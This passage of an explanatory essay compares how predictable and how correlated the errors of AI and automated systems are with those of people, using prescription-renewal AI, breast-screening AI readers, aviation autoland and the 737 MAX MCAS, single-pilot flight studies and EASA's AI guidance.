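Doctronic's system isn't locked. The agreement allows the company to train the AI on clinical outcomes and regularly update its guidelines. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after doctors found it too cautious. In the table, that would mean approving some of the 87 requests it referred unnecessarily. Unless the system can distinguish these from the 193 it was right to refer, it will start approving some of those too, and the agreement rate from before the change would not show how many.

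In the third phase, doctors might not quickly notice that an update is causing bad renewals. If it causes 20 in a month, a random 5% sample has a 36% chance of including none of them, and a 10% sample has a 12% chance.

The FDA has traditionally required a new review when a manufacturer makes a significant change to a device. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a study that the makers of IDx-DR ran at eight primary care practices in 2023, when they paired an improved version with a cheaper handheld camera. The new camera takes one picture of each eye instead of two and covers less of the retina, so the makers could not assume the 2018 results still applied.

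Since 2022, US law has also let the FDA approve some changes in advance. A manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan", which sets out the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A good plan lets a clinic predict the minimum performance of the next version, even though the software can change.

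A clinic may not be able to predict where an updated eye test will fail, even if the update passes the same evaluation as the old version. Suppose the update detects the 25 patients whom the old version missed but misses 25 others. Its sensitivity is unchanged, so it could still pass, but staff who had learned to double-check certain kinds of patient would now be checking the wrong ones. To prevent this, a plan for updates would have to limit both total errors and new errors on cases that the old version got right.

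These rules may have little effect on Doctronic. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah's programme, which leaves the state to decide how much new evidence each update needs.

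## Breast screening: two readers with different blind spots

IDx-DR diagnoses patients without a doctor, but in breast screening AI usually works alongside radiologists. How much it helps them depends partly on whether it misses the same cancers as they do.

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram (breast X-ray) and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Further discussion usually settles any disagreement. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite an analysis of earlier studies in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. At that rate, the second radiologist reads about 2,300 mammograms for each extra cancer. Even with double reading, Germany's programme detected only about 70% of cancers between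 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

Radiologists disagree about mammograms much as underwriters disagree about prices. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 50,000 women from two London screening centres. At one centre, the two readers disagreed about 891 of 23,019 women, or 3.9%. The rate is low because most mammograms look normal to both readers. Of the about 1,640 women whom at least one reader wanted to recall, the readers disagreed about just over half.

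Recall rates also vary between programmes. Without AI, radiologists recalled about 19 women per 1,000 in a Swedish trial, 38 in a German study and 42 in the London one. Some of this variation comes from the women's ages and how often they attend, but programmes also differ in how readily they recall people.

The second reader is often not independent of the first. In the Swedish region where the trial took place, the second radiologist can see the first one's verdict. In Britain, *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* found that two readers agreed more often when the more experienced one read first, though this did not visibly harm the service's results.

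### The MASAI trial

The Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI support or to ordinary double reading.

The AI, a commercial system called Transpara, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. The radiologists could see the score as they read, and for scores of 8 and above they could switch on marks that highlighted suspicious areas. They were told to recall women with the highest scores, roughly the top 1%, unless the AI had obviously raised a false alarm. They recalled only 39% of that group.

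The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The interval cancer counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

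| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost no extra false alarms.

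Interval cancers are those diagnosed between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last one, after screening found nothing. They were the trial's main outcome because they reveal some of what screening missed. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%. It narrowly showed this, but it did not show that AI lowers the rate.

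The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 65 may be cancers that radiologists would otherwise have found at the next round, and some may never have caused harm. Finding either kind raises sensitivity. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the other group, its sensitivity would still have been 338/(338 + 93), or 78.4%.

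The risk scores predicted well where radiologists would find cancer. In Lång and colleagues' interim analysis, 208 of the AI group's 244 cancers were among the 2,875 women who scored 10. Only six were among the 30,464 who scored 1 to 7, so radiologists read about 5,000 of those mammograms for each cancer they found. But the radiologists knew the scores and may have searched the low-scoring mammograms less carefully.

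### Which cancers each reader misses

A larger study in Germany recorded some of the cases in which the AI and the radiologists disagreed. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. Some of the researchers work for Vara, the company that makes the AI. With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. Radiologists chose when to use the AI rather than having it assigned at random, and some used it mainly for mammograms it had already tagged as normal, so the researchers adjusted for this statistically.

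The German system tagged the least suspicious mammograms as normal. It also had a "safety net" that alerted radiologists when they judged one of the most suspicious 1.5% to be clear. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their minds after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The other radiologist reading the same mammogram might have noticed some of these cancers anyway. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal. Comparing 204 and 20 doesn't show which reader is better, because the alerts and the normal tags apply to different mammograms and about 40% of mammograms had neither.

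The AI's misses and the radiologists' misses differ in kind as well as number. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers that were caught by either the AI or the human readers but not both. The median size was 9 mm for those the AI missed and 21 mm for those people missed. A radiologist would probably expect small cancers to be harder for a machine too, but other misses are more surprising. AuntMinnie's *AI performs well in large-scale breast screening study* shows two masses from a test with six radiologists. All six caught a dense mass that the AI missed, and all six missed a small irregular mass that the AI caught.

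Another possible difference in MASAI involves invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram. AI-supported screening found 31 of them, compared with 40 in the control group, though it found more of most kinds of cancer. The difference was not statistically significant, and Hernström and colleagues cite an earlier study that does not support the idea that the AI gives these cancers low scores.

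AI and human readers also share many blind spots. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, the AI failed to locate 13 cancerous lesions, and the median human error rate on those lesions was 63%.

The overlap was large in a South Korean study of women who had already had cancer in one breast and then developed it in the other, *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*. The researchers compared an AI's results on 454 of these cancers with what radiologists had originally seen on the mammograms:

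| | AI caught it | AI missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists caught it | 205 | 38 |
| Radiologists missed it | 66 | 145 |

If the misses were independent, the two readers would both have missed about 85 cancers, but they both missed 145. The correlation between their misses is about 0.54. Part of this correlation exists because some cancers hardly show up on a mammogram, so no reader could be expected to find them. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked back at the mammograms of 119 interval cancers and found visible signs in only 31%.

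### Why different errors help

Suppose a radiologist misses 20% of cancers and an AI misses 40%. If their misses are independent, 8% of cancers (0.2 × 0.4) are missed by both. Adding the AI can therefore cut missed cancers from 20% to 8%, even though it misses twice as many as the radiologist, as long as someone acts on its warnings.

With a correlation of ρ between the misses, the share that both miss is

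ab + ρ√[a(1 − a)b(1 − b)],

where a and b are the two miss rates. A correlation of 0.3 raises the result from 8% to about 14%. At the South Korean figure of 0.54 it would be nearly 19%, so the AI would add almost nothing to a radiologist who misses 20% alone.

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, uses the 8% calculation to argue that regulators and researchers should judge how reliable a person and an AI are together, and not reject an AI because it is inaccurate on its own. The paper is about spotting hazards in laboratories, where tired or distracted people overlook things that software might catch. Its figures are correct only if the person and the AI miss hazards independently, and its argument holds only if their misses are at most weakly correlated. A weak correlation may be a reasonable assumption for lapses of attention, but it is much less reasonable when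 the hazard itself is hard to see.

Correlated errors are also common outside medicine. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) found that people's forecasting errors were positively correlated with those of language models. Telling the models to focus on what others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't consistently remove it. Byun and Wilder also prove that someone unsure of an AI's quality can more easily guarantee a benefit from it when its errors are negatively correlated with their own.

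A more accurate AI isn't necessarily a better second reader, because it may improve only on cancers that radiologists already find. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested an update to an AI that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The new version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed and which were diagnosed before the next screening, the share was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% before.

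### When one reader overrules or follows the other

A second reader's warning is useful only if somebody believes it. Warren and colleagues, some of whom work at Google, tested this by replacing the second human reader with Google's AI. Pairs of experienced readers then decided the cases that each centre's rules would have sent to arbitration. The study used old mammograms, so the researchers knew which women had later developed cancer.

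In total, 371 of the cancers had appeared only after the original screening, either as interval cancers or at the next round three years later:

| First and second reader | Cancers flagged by either reader | Cancers recalled after arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 51 | 21 |
| Person and AI | 124 | 31 |

With the AI, the readers flagged more than twice as many of these cancers, so its blind spots did differ from theirs. But arbitration removed most of the benefit. Across all cancers, sensitivity was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% without it, which was not a significant improvement. Both figures are low because they include every cancer found over the following three years.

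The arbitrators had good reasons to doubt the AI. They overruled it on 2,307 women who had no cancer and 93 who did, so 96% of those decisions were right. Without arbitration, the person and the AI would together have recalled about 5,300 healthy women instead of about 1,400. The AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 overruled cancers whose location was known, but in another 24 it had marked only the cancer.

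Part of the problem was that the arbitrators could predict that most of the AI's disputed alarms would be false, but not which ones would be real. They did know that the AI could not compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones. Of the 21 readers who answered a survey, 12 considered it unreliable when earlier images existed. Earlier images existed for about 75% of the cancers on which they overruled the AI, compared with 50% of all the cases they arbitrated with it. Knowing about this weakness may have led them to reject some correct warnings. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that England launched a trial in November 2026 that will involve nearly 700,000 women. The trial may show how readers respond to AI when their decisions affect patients.

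Readers can also trust an AI too much. In the earlier example with independent misses, the AI misses 40% of cancers, and the radiologist would catch four-fifths of those, or 32% of all cancers. If the radiologist instead accepts the AI's wrong all-clear in a quarter of the cases they would have caught, the pair's miss rate doubles from 8% to 16%. If they accept it in more than three-eighths of those cases, the pair misses more cancers than the radiologist would alone.

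The German study contains a possible sign of this. Among mammograms that the AI tagged as normal, radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 when at least one of them used the AI's viewer and 0.23 when neither did. At the higher rate, they would have found about 36 cancers in the AI group instead of 20. But the numbers are small enough for chance to explain the difference, and radiologists using the AI recalled slightly more of the women with normal tags than those who didn't use it. Even if the AI did cause them to miss 16 cancers, its alerts led to many more diagnoses.

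MASAI's designers meant the scores to influence radiologists. They hoped low scores would lead to fewer false alarms and high scores to fewer missed cancers. The interval-cancer results suggest that this influence did no serious harm overall, but Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on AI as evidence of its safety accumulates.

### Second reader or replacement

Errors that resemble a person's are easier for people to foresee, but they may make an AI less useful as a second check. Suppose a clinic can choose between two AIs to support a radiologist who misses 20% of cancers. The first also misses 20%, and its misses have a correlation of 0.7 with the radiologist's. The second misses 40%, but its misses are uncorrelated with the radiologist's. Together, the radiologist and the first AI would fail to catch 15% of cancers, compared with 8% for the radiologist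 and the second AI.

The first AI would be the better replacement for a radiologist, because it misses half as many cancers and a colleague could predict many of its misses by asking which mammograms look difficult. The second would be the better partner for a radiologist if someone can tell which of its warnings to believe. A rule requiring AI errors to be predictable could therefore keep the more useful second reader out of the clinic if, in practice, it rewarded human-like errors.

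An AI's errors can be predictable even when they are unlike a person's. Only 0.9% of the images used to train the AI in the London study came from Siemens machines. On Siemens images, sensitivity was 5.7 percentage points lower with the AI than with two human readers, although this is based on 35 cancers. A radiologist might see nothing difficult about these images, but an engineer who knew the training data could have predicted the weakness and sent those mammograms to two people. For an AI that works as a second reader, a regulator could require a description of where it is likely to make errors and a count of the cancers that both it and the radiologists miss.

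## Aviation: a standard taken from pilots, and a wrong forecast of pilots

Breast-screening programmes use two readers because one may catch a cancer that the other misses. In the 1960s, British engineers used a similar principle to let airliners land themselves in fog. The Blind Landing Experimental Unit, a government research team, had begun work on the problem in 1945. *Blind Faith* (Ferrier, 2024) describes how the team fitted its test aircraft with radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground, and with autopilots that could follow a radio beam from the airfield. Engineers later developed automatic landing equipment for the Trident airliner and the Belfast, a military transport.

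The Air Registration Board, which set British airworthiness standards at the time, had to decide how safe such a landing should be. It started from the accident record of human pilots and set a higher standard for the machine. In 1968 its criteria were still in technical notes and working drafts because the board was reluctant to make firm rules for something so new.

Test landings alone could not show that the equipment was safe enough. If pilots had one fatal accident in every million landings and a regulator wanted automatic landing to be ten times as safe, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30 million automatic landings without a fatal accident. Britain's Department for Transport rejected a numerical target for self-driving vehicles partly because early deployments would produce too little data. Aircraft engineers could instead calculate the risk of a crash, because they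 could measure how often each part failed and work out which combinations of failures would cause one.

Suppose that one autopilot channel, with its own sensors and computer, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a landing. That is 1,000 times too high for a target of one in ten million. Adding a second channel shows when something is wrong, because the two disagree, but not which of them is right. With three channels, the two that agree can outvote the third, so the system fails only if at least two channels fail. If p is the chance that one channel fails, the chance of this is

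3p²(1 − p) + p³,

which is about 0.00000003, or one in 33 million landings. The system meets the target easily, even though each channel falls far short of it.

This calculation assumes that the channels fail independently. If 1% of a channel's failures also affect the other two, the system fails about once in a million landings, which is no better than human pilots. The system meets the target only if no more than about one in 1,400 of a channel's failures are shared. Separate computers don't help if all three channels contain the same design mistake or follow the same distorted radio beam.

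Comparing the channels also makes some failures easier to forecast. When one channel drops out early in the approach, the pilots know the next fault could leave them without a majority, and they can climb away while they still have height. The regulator's standard limited only the total number of accidents, but the design also warned pilots before many of them.

### One failure in a billion hours

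Regulators later applied similar reasoning to all the systems on a large airliner. A failure that would probably destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as happening no more than once in a billion flight hours.

This figure also comes from the record of aircraft flown by people. Airliners had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They guessed, for convenience, that about 100 different failures could destroy an airliner, and divided the allowed rate of system-failure accidents equally among them, which gives a limit of one per billion hours for each.

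A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can confirm the target by flying. Engineers again have to combine the failure rates of parts. This works fairly well for pumps and relays, whose failure rates can be measured, but less well for design errors. It works for pilots only if someone estimates how they will behave.

Estimates of pilots' behaviour matter a great deal because regulators allow milder failures to happen more often:

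| Worst likely effect of the failure | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|
| Major: more work for the crew and a smaller safety margin | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion flight hours |

Many failures are harmless if the pilots respond correctly and fatal if they don't. A manufacturer that assumes pilots will respond correctly can classify such a failure as "major" and build equipment that fails 10,000 times as often as the "catastrophic" category would allow.

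### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing made such an assumption about the 737 MAX. The aircraft's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. So Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. On each flight, it relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

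If that sensor wrongly indicated a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down in level flight. A pilot could stop it with switches on the control column, but it would start again five seconds after the pilot released them. To stop it for good, the pilots had to cut electrical power to the motor that moved the tail.

Boeing classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major". It assumed that pilots would notice the push at once, pull back against it and correct the tail's position, or else follow the memorised procedure for a runaway tail motor. In Boeing documents that a US House committee later made public, engineers estimated that pilots would typically react in about four seconds. The documents also record that taking more than ten seconds would be catastrophic. Boeing therefore knew that the outcome depended on the slowest crews, and a typical reaction time doesn't show how slow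 they would be.

A rough calculation shows how much safety depended on this forecast. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 hours and destroys the aircraft unless the crew stops it, crews can fail to stop it at most once in 10,000 times. Otherwise it will cause more than one crash per billion hours. In Kelly and Boring's nuclear example, operators with a complex job, high stress and barely enough time fail about once in ten attempts. At that rate, the fault would cause a crash every million hours, 1,000 times the limit.

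Flight Safety Foundation's *‘A Gap’* reports that Lion Air Flight 610 crashed after taking off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after taking off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two aircraft.

In both cases a false sensor reading activated not only MCAS but also, soon after take-off, the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. It also caused warnings that the two pilots' instruments disagreed about speed and altitude. Each of these warnings has its own procedure, and none of them pointed to MCAS. Boeing hadn't described the system in the Lion Air pilots' manuals. The Lion Air captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who corrected it less strongly, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

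The Ethiopian pilots did have a description of the problem, because Boeing had sent one to airlines after the Lion Air crash. They cut power to the tail motor, as the procedure required. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail with the manual wheel against the force of the air. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew survived the same fault on the same aircraft. MCAS activated repeatedly, and the pilots cut power to the tail motor and flew on to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped them work out what was wrong. Boeing's forecast would have been right for that flight, so a test with one good crew could easily have convinced people that it was correct.

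### What American investigators recommended

The National Transportation Safety Board took part in both 737 MAX investigations and published its recommendations in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), before the investigations were complete. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said in a statement that both crews had responded differently from what Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft, had expected. He added that the recommendations did not include an analysis of the pilots' actions. The board was concerned with the gap between the assumptions used in certification and what the crews had faced.

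Boeing had tested its assumption in a simulator, but it hadn't recreated the failure that caused the crashes. Air101 (2019) quotes Dana Schulze, an NTSB official, as saying that the tests "did not look at all potential flight deck alerts". The test pilots dealt with the tail's movement but not the false warnings that came with it in real flight. The nuclear crews at Halden had a similar problem when faulty instruments hid the signs they needed, and some analysts badly underestimated how often the crews would fail.

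The FAA's guidance had let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond correctly, and it gave no clear direction on how to account for several alerts at once, according to AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019). A manufacturer could follow the guidance and still base its safety case on a forecast that nobody had properly tested.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reports that the board wanted Boeing to change the aircraft's design, procedures or training so that less harm would follow if a crew did not react as forecast. The board also wanted "robust tools and methods" for checking assumptions about pilots, and similar reviews of most other passenger aircraft. It proposed that cockpit displays show pilots which action matters most when several alerts appear together.

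The recommended tests would make the forecast of pilots' responses more accurate, and the recommended design changes would make safety depend less on that forecast. If MCAS had compared two sensors and switched itself off when they disagreed, the crews would have had much less to recognise. Boeing made that change before the aircraft returned to service.

MCAS was predictable to anyone who knew its design. Given the same false reading, it would push the nose down every time, so it would have passed a test of consistency. The Lion Air pilots couldn't predict what it would do next because they didn't know it existed. A rule that an automated system must be as predictable as a person would therefore have to specify who must be able to predict it, including the people who have to take over when it fails. Even that would not have been enough for the Ethiopian crew, who knew about MCAS but had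 too little time and were flying too fast.

### One pilot at the controls

The 737 MAX had two pilots to deal with a failure. Manufacturers have since asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) about leaving one pilot alone during the cruise on long flights while the other sleeps. Airlines could then fly long routes with fewer pilots. EASA required the arrangement to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls, and commissioned a study to find out whether it could be.

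*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) brings together the results of a literature review, interviews with people in the industry, a survey of European pilots and experiments in realistic simulators of an Airbus A320 and an A350. The researchers then examined how more than 20 situations, including fires, fuel leaks, medical emergencies and hijackings, would differ with one pilot at the controls. In the experiments, a solo period lasted up to 150 minutes, including the time the other pilot needed to wake up and return to work.

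Pilots already fly alone for short periods. European rules let one pilot take a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes in the cockpit during the cruise, followed by 20 minutes to recover before taking control. The proposal would more than double the other pilot's time alone, and the sleeping pilot might be outside the cockpit.

#### Noticing that a pilot is ill

Co-pilots set a demanding baseline for detecting illness in a pilot. Rutten and colleagues cite a 1971 study in which pilots pretended to become subtly incapacitated. Their crewmates took 30 seconds to four minutes to notice, and 90 seconds on average. A co-pilot can see sweating, closing eyes or odd inputs, and can ask a question when something seems wrong.

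The researchers could not find equipment that detects as wide a range of problems. Cameras can measure how long a pilot's eyes stay closed, but sunglasses and changing light may interfere. Pilots are unlikely to accept sensors attached to the body. A system could look for illogical inputs, but during a quiet cruise a healthy pilot may make no inputs for a long time. It could also prompt the pilot to press a button at intervals, as some trains do, but this might distract a busy pilot.

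Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes. If a pilot collapsed at a random moment between visits, the average delay would be seven and a half minutes, five times as long as the co-pilots took in the 1971 study. The crew might also miss a pilot who was confused but awake, and cargo flights usually have no cabin crew.

Rutten and colleagues put the probability of sudden and complete incapacitation at around one in a million for pilots aged 55 to 65. If that is a rate per flight hour, then to keep crashes of this kind to one per billion hours, the monitor, the autopilot and the sleeping colleague must together save the aircraft in all but one of every 1,000 incapacitations. At that rate, two healthy pilots in the cockpit would both collapse in the same hour by coincidence about once in a trillion hours, though shared causes are far more likely to disable both.

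A sudden loss of cabin pressure is one such cause, and it is more dangerous when one pilot is asleep. At 35,000 feet, a person without oxygen can act usefully for 15 to 30 seconds. The researchers doubt that a sleeping pilot could wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask in that time.

#### Tiredness and waking up

Flying alone may also make a pilot more likely to fall asleep. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. They also reported feeling bored throughout. The experiment was small, and fatigue is a problem on ordinary flights too. Many pilots in the survey said they had fallen asleep at work or seen a colleague do so.

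If something goes wrong, the pilot on duty can wake the other, but people think poorly for up to 35 minutes after waking. The proposed procedure kept a newly woken pilot out of decisions until a fixed recovery time had passed. Most participants in the experiments found this hard to follow. Pilots considered it especially unrealistic for a captain to wait while a less senior colleague handled an emergency alone.

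The researchers discovered in a simulator, instead of after a crash, that a forecast of how pilots would behave was wrong. A safety case that assumed everyone would wait might have looked convincing on paper. Letting pilots decide when they are ready would not solve the problem, because people judge their own recovery badly and may return to work too soon.

One of the more favourable results was that crews dealt with an engine fire just as well after an interrupted solo period as after normal flying. But the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began, so the experiment didn't test the most worrying case, in which the fire wakes the pilot. It also had few participants, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

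#### Losing the second opinion

Two pilots constantly check each other's work. In the A350 experiment, a pilot who was alone during a medical emergency chose to divert to an unsuitable airport. Nobody noticed the mistake until the other pilot returned and the two worked through the decision together. They used FORDEC, a method in which pilots consider the facts, options, risks and benefits before deciding, then carry out the decision and check it.

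Software could check some of this work, but mainly the predictable tasks, such as comparing a planned altitude with the one a pilot enters. Deciding whether and where to divert for a sick passenger is much harder to reduce to rules, and a tired pilot most needs a second opinion on decisions like this. Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that could make up for the missing cross-check.

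Even a problem as predictable as toilet breaks was hard to solve. Healthy pilots need the toilet a little more than every two hours on average, and a solo period could last two and a half hours, so the pilot at the controls might have to wake a colleague who was not yet fit to fly.

#### Why the study could not show equal safety

EASA concluded that "an equivalent level of safety" between the two arrangements "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits. The researchers identified jobs that the second pilot does, looked for something that could do each as well, and in several cases found nothing. They did not measure a higher accident rate with one pilot, and no simulator experiment of this size could have.

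Part of the gap was a lack of information. Manufacturers told the researchers that their new aircraft would have systems to monitor pilots but gave no details, so nobody could estimate how well the systems would perform. Under EASA's requirement, missing evidence counts against the new arrangement. This could delay a change that turns out to be safe, but the company that wants the change is best able to supply the evidence.

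EASA plans to develop new cockpit technology on flights that still have two pilots and collect data on how well it works. A co-pilot would then be there to notice a monitoring system's mistakes, much as doctors check Doctronic's prescriptions in Utah before they reach a pharmacy. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the agency wants more research and new technology before it recommends going further. Flying an entire trip with one pilot would require even more of both, because no second pilot would be resting on board, able to take over.

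### What EASA would ask of AI

Systems that might one day replace a co-pilot's attention would probably use machine learning, which doesn't fit easily into aviation's usual methods. Engineers normally write down what a system must do, divide this into requirements for each part and test each part against its requirements. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities in September that a learning system's behaviour may be difficult to describe fully in this way. EASA had listed a "lack of predictability and explainability" among the main challenges in its first AI guidelines, according to NASA slides.

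In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI, which are not yet binding. They cover assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that public comment closed in March 2026 and that a second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released draft technical guidance, also not yet binding, that extends to "advanced automation", in which the human user may be far away or absent.

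The existing guidance for AI that assists or cooperates with people includes several requirements related to predictability. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, write that applicants must provide measurable limits on how well a model's performance carries over to new data, and must show that the model behaves stably in all the conditions it is meant to work in, including rare ones.

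An upper limit on a system's error rate with new data predicts only how many errors to expect overall. Suppose a system for recognising runways makes no mistakes on 30,000 independent test images. We can then be 95% confident that its error rate on similar images is below one in 10,000. But any errors it does make could all involve snow-covered runways in low sun, and the limit would not reveal this.

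Requiring stable behaviour throughout the permitted conditions is more useful for finding where errors will occur. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA wants evidence that these conditions contain no safety gaps. One method it suggests is to divide the conditions into small boxes, by speed, height, visibility and so on, and check that each box has enough data and stable results.

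If each measurement is divided into ten bands, each added measurement multiplies the number of boxes by ten. Seven measurements make ten million boxes, which a computer can check. Twenty make 10²⁰, which would take a computer about three million years at a million boxes a second. A camera image has far more than 20 measurements, so an engineer has to decide which features matter and may leave out the one that causes a failure.

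#### An AI whose errors are all known

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center show what is possible when the number of cases is manageable. Their example is a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them how to avoid it. Engineers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table. The real system's original table takes up hundreds of gigabytes, while a current flight computer may have only 512 megabytes of memory.

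A small neural network can reproduce most of the table in much less space, but it gets some entries wrong. The researchers therefore run it on every entry and store the correct answers for its mistakes in a second, smaller table. Under this arrangement, which they call a safety net, the onboard computer looks in the smaller table first and uses the network only if the situation isn't there.

They tested it on simplified versions of the horizontal and vertical warning systems. The best networks reproduced at least 97% of the entries, and the small tables corrected the rest, so the combined system gave the right answer for every entry. It was almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table for horizontal advice and more than ten times smaller for vertical advice.

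This goes much further than requiring the network to be as predictable as a person. The engineers know every entry the network gets wrong, so they can correct the errors before anyone relies on it. The network doesn't have to be accurate, since a worse one only needs a larger table of corrections.

The guarantee covers only the situations in the table, though. An aircraft's distance or angle can fall between two entries, and checking the entries on either side doesn't prove the network is right in between. An earlier version of the method checked whole regions instead of single points, but only for fixed aircraft speeds and one value of the time to closest approach. The simplified tables are also up to 10,000 times smaller than those for the full system.

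Most uses of AI have no such table. Nobody has a list of every view of a runway with the right answer beside each, or of every way a pilot might look when falling ill. For those uses, EASA's box method can narrow down where errors might be, but engineers can't find and correct all of them in advance.

#### The people in the forecast

EASA's September paper also suggests questions about the people who will use these systems. One is whether "the expected human role" is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. Asking this about MCAS would have led to a test with all the false alarms switched on. Another is how an operator would detect and manage unexpected behaviour once a system is in service. By including that question, EASA accepts that some unexpected behaviour will get past the checks.

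Some developers hope to help with the kind of decisions that went wrong in the A350 experiment. Ryan describes FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system that helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. Its Spanish developer, Kairós Aeroespacial, stresses that the pilot still makes the decision. For a pilot flying alone, such a system could usefully replace a colleague's check only if it detected mistakes the pilot had missed and the pilot could tell when to believe it.

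None of the questions in EASA's September paper is about whether an AI system is as predictable as the person it would replace. In some ways the agency's technical guidance requires more than that, since no airline has to show that a co-pilot's judgement covers every condition a flight might meet. Pilots qualify by passing examinations on a sample of situations, and examiners trust them to cope with the rest.

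## Whether people can tell where a language model will fail

People who see a language model answer a few questions well often assume that it can handle similar ones. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025), an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, argues that this assumption is much safer with people than with models.

Schneier and Sanders write that people tend to make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too, and is likely to answer "I don't know" to some of them. They write that language models' errors seem random and don't cluster around any topic, and that the models are just as confident when wrong. A model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to claim that cabbages eat goats. If so, a supervisor would not know which answers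 to check, as with the imaginary claims model that errs on 10% of claims of every kind.

The essay acknowledges some similarities between models and people. For example, small changes in wording can change a model's answer, and they also change people's answers to opinion polls. But the essay slightly overstates how predictable human mistakes are. It lists fatigue among the things that make them predictable, but knowing that a worker is tired hardly helps to identify which cases will go wrong.

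### Whether errors cluster by topic

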